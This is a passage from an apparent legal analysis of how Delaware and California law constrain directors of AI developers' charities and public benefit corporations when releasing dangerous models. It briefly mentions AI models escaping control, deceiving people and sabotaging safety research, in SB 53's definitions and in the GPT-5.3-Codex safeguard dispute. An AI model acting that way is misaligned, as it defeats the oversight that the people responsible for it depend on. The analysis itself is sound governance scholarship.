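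If obedience is a separate duty rather than part of loyalty, a director's honest belief that an act served the purpose matters less and may be no defense. Treating obedience as part of loyalty also makes it easier to recover money, because a Delaware corporation's certificate can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. A strict duty of obedience would keep directors from adapting when circumstances changed, because they would have to follow the founders' plans to the letter. In Delaware, the "palpable and identifiable threat" rule achieves much of what a duty of obedience would, though it goes by a different name.

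### Means and purposes

Judges defer to directors about how to pursue a charity's purpose, but they decide for themselves whether an act falls within that purpose. The board of a cancer charity can choose between paying for surgery and paying for drug trials, even if a judge thinks it has chosen badly. If the board buys a football club, the judge will not defer to its opinion that the purchase falls within the charity's purpose. In *Summers v. Cherokee Children & Family Services, Inc.* (2002), the Tennessee Court of Appeals reviewed a trial judge's finding, made without a trial, that two nonprofits had abandoned their charitable purposes for private ones. The trial judge had also ordered a receiver to take charge of their remaining assets.

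*Oberly* shows how much a director can do without threatening a charity's purpose. Fred Kirby, who ran his family's charitable foundation, secretly made his wife and four children its members, and together they removed his siblings from the board. He had also left two seats empty for eleven years, though the certificate required him to fill them. The court found that none of this had endangered the charity. Under his management, the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million and its yearly grants from $200,000 to $8 million. The court agreed that he had violated the certificate, but gave no remedy because he had since filled the seats. A developer that broke a safety rule but finished the missing safeguards before anyone sued might also avoid a remedy.

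Directors who approved a release in breach of a safety framework would say that they had only chosen a means. OpenAI adopted its framework as a way of pursuing the Mission, and waiving one of its rules is also a choice of means. The directors could also cite the Kirby case, in which the founder's son had written a letter saying he wished later generations of the family to be interested in managing the foundation. The court gave the letter no legal weight because the certificate was clear without it, and a safety framework is likewise a statement of intentions outside the certificate. And if judges treated every dangerous release as outside the purpose, the business judgment rule would protect very little, because a plaintiff can describe almost any bad decision as a threat to the charity's goals.

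An attorney general would answer that the rule in *Oberly* covers threats, so nobody has to wait for the harm. The framework identifies a danger in the company's own words, and the test results show that the model has reached it. Even the Kirby letter helps the attorney general a little, because the court said such a letter might have helped to resolve an ambiguity in the certificate, and "benefits all of humanity" is far more ambiguous than a clause about who elects a foundation's members.

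The directors have the better argument about most breaches, because the framework is a plan, and a plan is a means to the purpose. A court should treat a breach as a question of purpose rather than means only if the evidence before the directors showed that the release would probably defeat the purpose, and they had no good answer to that evidence.

Suppose the safety staff report that a model gives novices real help with biological weapons and that its safeguards often fail. If the directors conclude from other evidence that a release to a few vetted laboratories is safe, they have chosen a means of pursuing the charity's purpose. But if they accept the staff's findings and let the company release the model to everyone anyway, a court could fairly call that a palpable threat to the purpose. Following a careful procedure would not make the decision valid, because the Delaware court said that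 even disinterested directors cannot validly approve a clear threat to a charity's purpose. At OpenAI, the PBC releases the models, so the charity's own act would be approving the release or failing to stop it.

### Conflicts of interest and overlapping boards

Courts stop deferring to directors who had a conflict of interest, did not inform themselves, or acted in bad faith. All three are open to dispute when a charity's directors also sit on the board of the company that profits from the release, as most of OpenAI's directors do.

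*Oberly* was a case about overlapping boards. The foundation owned 15% of Alleghany, a company that Fred Kirby chaired. Tax law required the foundation to sell most of this stake, and in 1985 it exchanged its shares for American Express stock that Alleghany held. Fred and his brother, who sat on both boards, stayed out of Alleghany's vote but voted for the deal as directors of the foundation. The court held that staying out of Alleghany's vote did not remove their conflict of interest, because they could still have favored Alleghany at the foundation's expense. Their two sisters had a conflict simply because they owned large blocks of Alleghany stock.

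Because there were no independent directors to approve the exchange, all four had to prove that both the dealing and the price were fair, a test called entire fairness. They passed because the foundation's lawyer had bargained for more than a month and got the market price, which was probably more than another buyer would have paid.

By this reasoning, a charity's directors have a conflict if they own large stakes in an AI company and are deciding whether it may release a profitable model. It is less clear whether a seat on the company's board is enough. It was enough in the Sibley Hospital case, where Gesell held that a board member should not vote to do business with a bank if he also sat on its board, even if he owned none of it. But a release is not a deal between the charity and the company, so a court has no price to check, and a charity that owns part of the company also profits.

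OpenAI directors who sit on both corporations' boards have a further defense. On safety and security issues they must consider only the Mission, so they owe both corporations the same duty. But this defense does not remove the conflict created by a director's own shares, and it does not cover a launch that OpenAI treats as purely commercial.

A director who sits on both boards may also feel pressure from investors. Not For Private Gain points out that the PBC's shareholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A director who keeps blocking profitable releases could lose their PBC seat. The attorneys general require directors with both roles to attend yearly training on their duties, but the campaigners doubt that even conscientious people could consistently keep the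 roles separate.

Boards usually handle a conflict of interest by letting the other directors decide. Under a California statute, a contract between a charity and another corporation that share directors stands if the shared directors disclose their position and do not vote, or if the contract is "just and reasonable" for the charity. Aprill and Horwitz observe that abstaining may be impossible when the shared directors are a majority, and they advise such boards to document their decisions. Delaware courts would accept approval by a committee of independent directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court said it would examine that approval more closely for a charity than for a business.

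The burden of proof could decide a case about AI risk, because nobody can show with much confidence whether a new model will cause a disaster. An attorney general who has to prove that a release was unreasonable will usually fail, and directors who have to prove that it was fair could fail on the same evidence.

### Uninformed directors and bad faith

Directors may rely on experts, but the Sibley Hospital ruling does not allow them to ignore the experts' reports. A board that approved a release on the chief executive's word, without looking at the test results, would probably lose the protection of the rule. Directors who also sit on the company's board have access to its papers, so it is harder for them to plead ignorance.

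Directors don't need to commission every possible study. The Kirbys never asked an investment bank whether their exchange was fair, and the court accepted this because a bank's opinion would have cost a lot and changed nothing. A board with good internal evidence could make the same argument for skipping an outside safety test. The argument is much weaker if the framework called for that test, since the company had already decided it needed one.

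Bad faith is the most serious of the three and the hardest to prove. Directors would have no claim to deference if they approved a release to raise the share price while believing it would harm humanity, or if they knowingly broke the law. Sitting on both boards gives directors a possible motive but does not prove bad faith. Gesell rejected a claim that the Sibley board members had conspired to enrich their banks, because the patients had shown little more than the ties between the hospital and the banks.

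### Whether charities' directors deserve this deference

A judge reviewing a model's release would have to weigh tests of its dangerous abilities, even though specialists dispute those tests. After an accident, a risk that had looked like one in a thousand can easily seem obvious. Liability would also push directors toward withholding models, because the victims of a released model are visible, unlike the patients whom a withheld model might have cured.

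But part of the case for deferring to business directors is that stockholders can vote directors out and can invest in many companies, so that one failed gamble does not ruin the stockholders. Humanity can't spread its risk that way, and many charities' boards choose their own successors. Gesell noted that Sibley Hospital's board did so, and that no public authority regulated the hospital closely.

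In *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general complained that a charity's beneficiaries had to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law gives him the job of protecting them. It partly made up for the lack of stockholders by saying that judges can remove a "faithless fiduciary" from a charity's board, whereas in a business they should generally leave that to stockholders. Aprill and Horwitz write that attorneys general tend to focus on cases of self-dealing, perhaps because it is easier to identify than divided loyalty. If Lévesque is right that AI companies ultimately put financial interest first, judges have less reason to presume good faith when a charity shares its directors with an AI company.

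Judges also have a strong reason to act before a release that could cause a pandemic, because they can't undo that harm the way they can order directors to repay a bad investment. This isn't a reason for judges to choose the acceptable level of risk. Before a release, hindsight can't distort their view, and they need little technical knowledge to check whether the directors read the test results and answered their own staff's warnings. After a disaster, judges have more reason to defer about how large the risk had seemed, and a judgment against the directors does much less good. The "special duty" in *Oberly* gives Delaware's judges some basis for closer review before a release, but they do not seem to have applied it to a decision about safety.

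## How Delaware law protects the directors of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic each release their models through a PBC, whose directors have more protection than a charity's. They can rely on the business judgment rule and on Delaware's statutory safe harbor for PBC directors. Delaware created the PBC form in 2013, but its courts first gave direct guidance on these directors' duties in a July 2026 decision, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned a student lender that had run short of cash, but it shows how hard it would be for a stockholder to win a suit over an unsafe release.

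### The balancing requirement

Section 365(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a PBC's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A PBC's directors can therefore help employees or neighbors for their own sake, whereas an ordinary corporation's directors may help them only as a way of making stockholders better off.

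A release that breaks a safety framework affects all three interests. It brings in revenue, exposes people to harm that the model might help someone cause, and bears on whether the company is developing AI responsibly. But the statute doesn't assign weights to these interests, so a board that cared a great deal about revenue and a little about safety could still say that it had struck a balance. The balancing requirement also applies to how the board manages "the business and affairs" of the company, which could describe its conduct over several years. Directors might therefore defend a risky release by pointing to an earlier, cautious decision.

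### The safe harbor

Under section 365(b), the PBC rules give directors no duty to a person based on that person's interest in the public benefit or on how the company's conduct affects them. If a PBC released a model that helped criminals shut down a city's water supply, the residents could not sue the directors for failing to balance their interests, even though section 365(a) requires directors to consider those interests.

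The rest of the subsection is the safe harbor, which covers any decision "implicating the balance requirement". The law deems a director to have met his or her fiduciary duties if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To defeat the last condition, a plaintiff must show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, so even a poor decision can meet it.

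The safe harbor applies to each director separately, so one director's conflict of interest does not automatically expose the others. It covers only directors, so an officer who helps to approve a release but isn't on the board would have to rely on the ordinary rules. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are both directors and chief executives, and no court seems to have decided whether a release that one of them approves as chief executive is a "director's decision".

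### Failures to balance and bad faith

An exculpation clause in a corporation's certificate can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. A plaintiff who wants damages will therefore try to describe a failure to balance competing interests as bad faith or disloyalty.

Section 365(c) largely protects directors from personal liability for failing to meet the balancing requirement. Unless they have a conflict of interest, such a failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on exculpation or on when a company may cover its directors' legal costs. Before 2020, a PBC had to write this protection into its certificate. It now applies unless the certificate provides otherwise, so a developer that wanted its directors exposed to personal liability could add a sentence to its certificate removing the protection.

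Exculpation protects directors from damages but not from an injunction, which is mainly what a stockholder trying to stop a release would want. It can still make it harder for a stockholder to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). The stockholder must normally ask the board to bring the claim first, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider that request impartially. Directors can usually consider it impartially if exculpation leaves them with no real risk of paying damages.

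Under section 365(c), owning the PBC's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over balancing, except where it would in an ordinary corporation. A founder with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares can therefore vote on a profitable release and normally still count as disinterested, because the other stockholders gain in proportion. The reasoning in *Oberly* suggests the opposite for a charity's directors. If a member of both of OpenAI's boards owned a large block of the PBC's stock, those shares could create a conflict when the director voted on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's.

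### The report to stockholders

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must contain the board's own objectives and standards, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company does not have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

The report could help a plaintiff if the board named its safety framework there as the standard for measuring the public benefit. After telling stockholders this, the directors could hardly claim later that the framework had nothing to do with the balance. They would also have to report their compliance honestly. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information can breach their duties even if they are not asking for a vote. A report that hid a serious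 breach might therefore be easier to challenge than the breach itself.

### The ownership threshold

Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million in market value, whichever is less.

For a company the size of OpenAI, listing the shares greatly reduces the stake needed to sue. If an unlisted PBC is worth $852 billion and all its shares have the same value, 2% is about $17 billion of stock. Only a few of the largest investors could sue, and they usually have the most to gain from a fast release. Once the company lists its shares, $2 million of stock is enough, which at the same valuation is about 1/426,000 of the company. The 2% test is easier to meet only if a listed company is worth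 less than $100 million.

Anthropic is now a listed company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the stock sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. At the opening price, 17,938 shares, worth about $2 million, would meet section 367's ownership requirement. Without the rule for listed companies, plaintiffs would have needed around $40 billion of stock. A small pension fund or a few wealthy people who worry about AI safety could easily put together $2 million.

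Stockholders would need more shares to sue if the price fell first, as it might after a disastrous release. Section 327 also requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the challenged decision, unless the shares later passed to the plaintiff by operation of law, as in an inheritance. People who first bought Anthropic's stock on Nasdaq in November 2026 therefore can't bring a derivative suit over the rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy that February, though they could bring one over a later release.

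### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

The first test of these provisions involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. In January 2025 it was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, offered it $20 million. They already held about 25% of its common stock and nearly $109 million of its debt. Their terms would let them convert the debt into stock at $2.25 a share, about a seventh of the price at MPower's last financing round, in 2021, and end up with almost 85% of the company.

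MPower's board appointed a committee of three directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser and looked for a better offer. Stockholders with more than half of the shares objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal in March 2025 without one. Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the shares then sued the committee members for breach of fiduciary duty, and the two firms for helping them.

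On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) of Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* without a trial. He assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and asked whether they could support a finding that the safe harbor did not apply. He put the burden of pleading such facts on the stockholders.

The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were disinterested and that the complaint had no facts showing gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. They therefore had to argue for a stricter test than the business judgment rule. When directors sell control of an ordinary corporation, Delaware courts apply "enhanced scrutiny" and ask whether the directors acted reasonably to get the best price. Cook held that a PBC's directors have no duty to get the best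 price, since they must also consider other interests. He did not decide whether courts should still examine a PBC's sale more closely, because he thought the complaint failed even under the stricter test.

The claim failed because it concerned only the stockholders' own financial interests. They said that the committee's adviser should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook wrote that stockholders had to plead facts about all "three interests they are required to consider and balance" to show that a PBC's directors had been unreasonably uninformed. These stockholders had pleaded nothing about the students whom MPower served or anyone else the deal affected.

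Cook treated the safe harbor's last condition as a test for waste, an old doctrine against giving away the company's property. For a transaction to be waste, the company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower had received money it urgently needed, so the deal was not waste.

In their brief, the stockholders added that the committee had never balanced the three interests. Cook rejected this because it was not in their complaint and they had no facts to support it. They could have used their right to inspect the company's records before suing, but had not. He accepted that a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by proving that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests. But he noted that section 365(c) seems to rule this out for exculpation purposes, at least where the directors have no conflict and the certificate doesn't provide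 otherwise. The defendants had not relied on that subsection, so he did not decide the point.

The dismissal also ended the claim against the two investment firms, because under the safe harbor there was no breach for them to have helped with. Exculpation, by contrast, only excuses a director from paying damages, so others can still be liable for helping with a breach. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider or investor that pressed a PBC to release a model early could not be liable for helping its directors breach their duties if the safe harbor covered all of those directors.

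Law firms read the decision as good news for boards, with some warnings. Simmerman and her co-authors, whose firm also worked on Anthropic's stock market listing, concluded that disinterested and informed boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Wachtell Lipton (2026) cautioned that PBC status "is not a free pass" and advised directors to keep a clear record that they had considered the relevant interests. If boards follow this advice, a plaintiff who alleges that the directors never balanced those interests will usually face minutes recording that they did, but it will be harder to tell whether the discussion was serious.

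### Applying the safe harbor to a release

*Drakes Landing* concerned a financing, and Cook wrote nothing about product safety. Applying his reasoning to the release of an AI model is therefore an inference, and the Delaware Supreme Court could reject parts of that reasoning. But the safe harbor covers any decision that implicates the balance, and a decision by Anthropic to release a dangerous model clearly does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the usual three-way balance on its opening page and makes no exception there for safety.

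A court would probably also apply the test that is easier for directors to meet, because a release does not transfer control of the company. Under that test, directors would count as informed unless they had been grossly negligent. The table shows how a court might treat some facts that a stockholder could plead.

| Fact in the complaint | Likely effect on the safe harbor |
| --- | --- |
| The model crossed a threshold in the framework before the safeguards were ready | None by itself, because the statute does not refer to the framework |
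| The directors read the test results, heard the safety staff's objections and approved the release anyway | None, and the fact helps the directors by showing that they were informed |
| The model later helped someone to commit a serious crime | None by itself, because a court looks at what the directors knew when they decided |
| The directors owned stock that rose after the release | None, unless the stock would create a conflict in an ordinary corporation |
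| The directors knew that the model had failed its safety tests and chose not to look at the results | Might defeat it, because they may have been grossly negligent |
| The board's papers covered revenue and left out the people at risk | Might defeat it, depending on how courts read the rule about three interests |
| A director stood to receive a large personal payment from a customer if the release went ahead | Would probably defeat it for that director |

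A breach of the framework therefore does little for the plaintiff by itself, but it can help show that the directors were uninformed. If the framework required a report on biological weapons before any release, and the board voted without that report, the directors lacked information that their own company considered necessary. Delaware law generally allows directors to rely in good faith on officers, so they could answer that officers had told them the model was safe. This defense would fail if the directors knew that the officers had not seen the report either.

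The fact about the board's papers is harder to assess because Cook's statement on the three interests can be read in two ways. It may mean that directors must inform themselves about each interest, in which case a board that studied only revenue was not informed. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests a reading more favorable to directors, who could defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of the three. The outcome gives some support to this second reading, since the stockholders had complained about the committee's work on one interest and lost. But the committee had hired an adviser and sought other offers, so it had not ignored that interest. A court that had to choose would probably require some attention to each interest, because protecting directors who looked only at revenue would make the balancing requirement almost pointless. Morrison Foerster also advises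 directors to consider and document all three.

If courts apply the waste test to releases, the safe harbor's last condition will almost never help a plaintiff, because a dangerous model can earn the company billions of dollars. A plaintiff could argue that Cook's test suits an exchange of property, which a release is not. Under the statute's wording, the question is whether any person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve, and hardly anyone would approve of giving the public a model that both the tests and the directors' own staff had identified as likely to cause a pandemic. This is a reasonable argument from the text, but no court has accepted it.

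The safe harbor protects cautious directors just as well. A stockholder who thought Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models had cost too much money could meet the $2 million threshold, but a complaint about lost revenue alone would have the same defect as the complaint against MPower's committee. Anthropic's directors may need protection from such stockholders more often than from stockholders who want more safety.

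### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI's certificate includes a clause, adopted to satisfy the attorneys general, that lets the PBC's directors consider only the Mission on safety and security issues. A decision made on that basis may not be one "implicating the balance requirement", in which case the safe harbor would not cover it. No court has ruled on this.

A stockholder might first argue that the clause is invalid. Section 365(a) provides that the board "shall" balance the three interests and, unlike section 365(c), makes no exception for a certificate that provides otherwise. The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)", the basic rule that a board manages the corporation except as the statute or the certificate provides. That rule gives certificates a lot of room to limit what directors do. The clause also covers only part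 of the board's work, so the directors can still balance the three interests in managing the business as a whole. A court would probably uphold the clause, but the wording of section 365(a) leaves some doubt.

If the clause is valid, the safe harbor arguably doesn't cover safety decisions, because the directors have nothing to balance when they make them. The legislature protected PBC directors because they have to balance competing interests, and someone will always be unhappy with the result. Under the clause, OpenAI's directors have only one goal when they decide on safety, as a charity's directors do, and no similar statute protects directors of charities.

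The argument for the safe harbor relies on the breadth of the word "implicating". A release affects the stockholders' wealth and the safety of the public even if the directors may not consider the stockholders' wealth. The Mission is also the PBC's specific public benefit, so the directors are still dealing with one of the three interests in section 365(a). On this view, the certificate has settled how to balance the interests on safety, and a decision that follows the certificate is still a balancing decision.

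This second argument is hard to reconcile with *Drakes Landing*. If directors count as informed only if they have looked into all three interests, OpenAI's directors would have to study how a release would affect stockholders and then ignore what they had learned. A court could avoid this by requiring them to be informed only about what the certificate lets them consider, but it would then be applying a different test from the one Cook described.

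The answer would make little difference for directors who studied the risks, had no conflict and honestly thought that a release would benefit humanity, because the business judgment rule would protect them anyway. It would matter more for directors who fell short on any of these points. Without the safe harbor, they could not rely on the narrow test for waste. They might also lose the protection of section 365(c), which applies to failures to balance and does not mention failures to follow a stricter rule in the certificate. Their own stock could then look more like a conflict, since it would give them a reason to care about stockholders' financial returns, which they were supposed to ignore.

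The ownership threshold in section 367 applies only to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. If a safety decision at OpenAI falls outside that requirement, an employee with a few shares might be able to sue over it, even before OpenAI lists its stock. OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to argue that the decision falls within the requirement, because they could then use both the threshold and the safe harbor.

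Even if the directors won that argument, the safe harbor covers only fiduciary duties. A certificate is also a kind of contract between the company and its stockholders, which courts enforce according to its terms. Suppose the minutes show that the PBC's directors studied a model's dangers thoroughly and then approved its release because a delay would hurt the stock market listing. They were informed and may have been disinterested, but they considered something that the certificate barred them from considering. A court could stop the release on that ground without finding that any director had breached a fiduciary duty.

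If OpenAI treated a launch as a commercial matter rather than a safety issue, the ordinary balance and the safe harbor would both apply. But a court would decide for itself whether the launch was a safety issue, and a breach of the Preparedness Framework could help a plaintiff considerably in showing that it was. OpenAI wrote the framework to decide when a model is safe enough to release, so it could hardly claim that waiving one of the framework's thresholds was a purely commercial choice.

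### The Foundation as a stockholder

Residents of a city harmed by one of OpenAI's models can't sue the PBC's directors over the Mission, but the OpenAI Foundation can. Its 26% stake is far above the 2% threshold, and Not For Private Gain put the stake's value at close to $200 billion in September 2026. Unlike most large investors, the Foundation also has a legal duty to put the Mission ahead of its returns.

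The PBC's directors might reply that the Foundation's real complaint is harm to the public, and that under section 365(b) they owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. This reply is weak because the Foundation would be suing as a stockholder, and section 367 would make no sense if stockholders could not enforce the parts of the balancing duty that concern other people.

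The Foundation can halt a release or remove the PBC's directors more quickly than it could win a lawsuit. It would need to sue mainly if the PBC ignored the committee, or if the Foundation wanted compensation after a release damaged the company. The main obstacle to suing is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be voting to sue themselves. The Foundation could reduce this problem by delegating the decision to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who serve only the nonprofit. If its board refused even to consider a strong claim, the attorneys general could treat the refusal as a breach of the directors' duties to the charity, which the PBC statute's safe harbor does not cover.

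## When breaking the framework also breaks the law

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a breach that used to be a lapse in company policy can now be illegal. Delaware law lets directors take large risks but not knowingly break the law, and directors who knowingly allow an illegal breach lose most of the protection it would otherwise give them.

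### Knowing violations of the law

Delaware's Court of Chancery stated the rule in *In re Massey Energy Co.* (2011). An explosion at a Massey coal mine in West Virginia had killed 29 miners the year before. Stockholders alleged that the directors had let managers flout mine-safety law, and asked the court to block the company's sale to a rival. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine let the sale go ahead but thought the claim against the directors was strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote, so a director can't be loyal to a corporation by knowingly having it seek profit through illegal acts.

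Massey's managers believed they understood mine safety better than the regulators did. Strine answered that people who run a corporation may lobby to change a law they dislike but must try in good faith to comply with it until it changes. A developer that broke a legally binding framework because it had thought of a better safeguard would be in much the same position as Massey's managers.

The rule also applies when directors break the law for the sake of the mission. Delaware corporations, including charities and PBCs, may have only lawful purposes, so no purpose clause can authorize lawbreaking. Suppose a statute obliges a company to follow its framework, which requires an outside laboratory to approve a model before release. If the directors learn that an immediate release would help water utilities fend off a wave of cyberattacks, they must still wait for the laboratory or amend the framework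 first, even if they are right that humanity would benefit. They also cannot treat a fine as a cost of releasing early.

The safe harbor for PBC directors in section 365(b) probably doesn't change this. It protects decisions that balance three interests, and directors have no authority to weigh those interests against obeying the law. A director could still argue that it covers an informed, disinterested decision to break a minor rule, because it has no express exception for illegal acts. Section 365(c) doesn't help directors who knowingly break the law, because Delaware's exculpation statute separately denies them protection.

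### The duty to watch for violations

Directors rarely vote to break a law, so plaintiffs more often argue that the directors failed to watch for violations. This theory comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), about a health care company that had paid about $250 million for giving doctors money for referrals. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore what they learn from it. This duty is part of the duty of loyalty, so exculpation does not cover breaches of it. Chancellor William Allen called the theory possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on.

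In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. Managers had received growing evidence of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report such evidence. Blue Bell argued that it had followed various food regulations, but the court replied that managers' routine compliance did not show that the board had tried to oversee safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

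*In re Boeing* (2021) arose from two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim because, on the facts alleged, the board had no regular way of hearing about aircraft safety and had treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Citigroup's stockholders had failed in 2009 with a claim that looks similar. They alleged that the directors had ignored plain signs of a housing market collapse and let the bank lose billions of dollars on mortgage investments. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed their oversight claim. He reasoned that directors must watch for fraud and illegality, but that a bank makes money by taking risks, and a court would be second-guessing a business decision if it held directors liable for misjudging a risk.

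The release of a dangerous model resembles both kinds of case. It can kill people, as contaminated food can, but food and aircraft are heavily regulated, and the courts relied on that regulation in *Marchand* and *Boeing*. The closest precedent from the software industry favors directors. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose customers had downloaded an update containing hackers' code, partly because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the company itself broke any law. Before 2026 an AI developer's board could similarly have argued that how much to test a model was a matter of business risk, but California's statute makes that argument much weaker.

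### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires some AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates, and have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or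 escapes control.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, and the risks of using models inside the company. The act doesn't specify how strict the approach must be, so a developer could set very high thresholds and comply with them easily. The developer must review the framework every year and, after a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore release a model under a changed rule weeks before it publishes or explains the change.

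The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfill the framework by the time it releases a new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The act excuses such a statement if it was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, but has no similar exception for failing to comply with the framework itself.

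The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether a safeguard missing for a month counts once or thirty times. The act doesn't provide for an order stopping a release, but the attorney general could seek one under California's unfair competition law, which lets him sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

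Enforcement has barely begun, and no court seems to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), its press release on the subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November under the unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

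### New York and federal preemption

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in 2026, it follows California's law closely and requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

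SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms, but Congress does not seem to have passed anything that overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Directors who ignored SB 53 because they expected Congress to override it or a court to strike it down would be doing what Strine ruled out.

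### Which framework the law covers

The framework that a developer must legally follow may not be its best-known one. Anthropic calls version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In that policy, it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats. It addresses the specific thresholds set by laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". If Anthropic published a Risk Report two weeks late, it would break the policy, but it would break SB 53 only if its compliance framework contained the same promise.

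An attorney general could answer that a company can't choose which of its documents the law covers. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy quite well. Anthropic also concedes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". But the act penalizes a developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", in the singular, and a court would probably accept the document the developer published as that framework. That might change if the document relied on the Responsible Scaling Policy for most of its content.

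The ban on misleading statements is broader, because it also covers what a developer says anywhere about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. If Anthropic announced that it had kept every safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew it had switched off the protections against biological weapons, the announcement could violate SB 53 even if switching them off did not.

OpenAI has had a separate framework for SB 53 since May 2026. Waiving a threshold in the Preparedness Framework is now illegal only if the SB 53 framework also commits the company to that threshold. OpenAI's statement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach would help an attorney general argue that this commitment exists, but the SB 53 framework's exact wording would matter more.

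### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, said the company was treating it as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the first time it had done so at a launch. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but could not rule it out.

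The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without all the safeguards that this level required. Its complaint concerned safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, rather than protection against human hackers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's measures at launch included automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. The group said that the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

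OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that proxy tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

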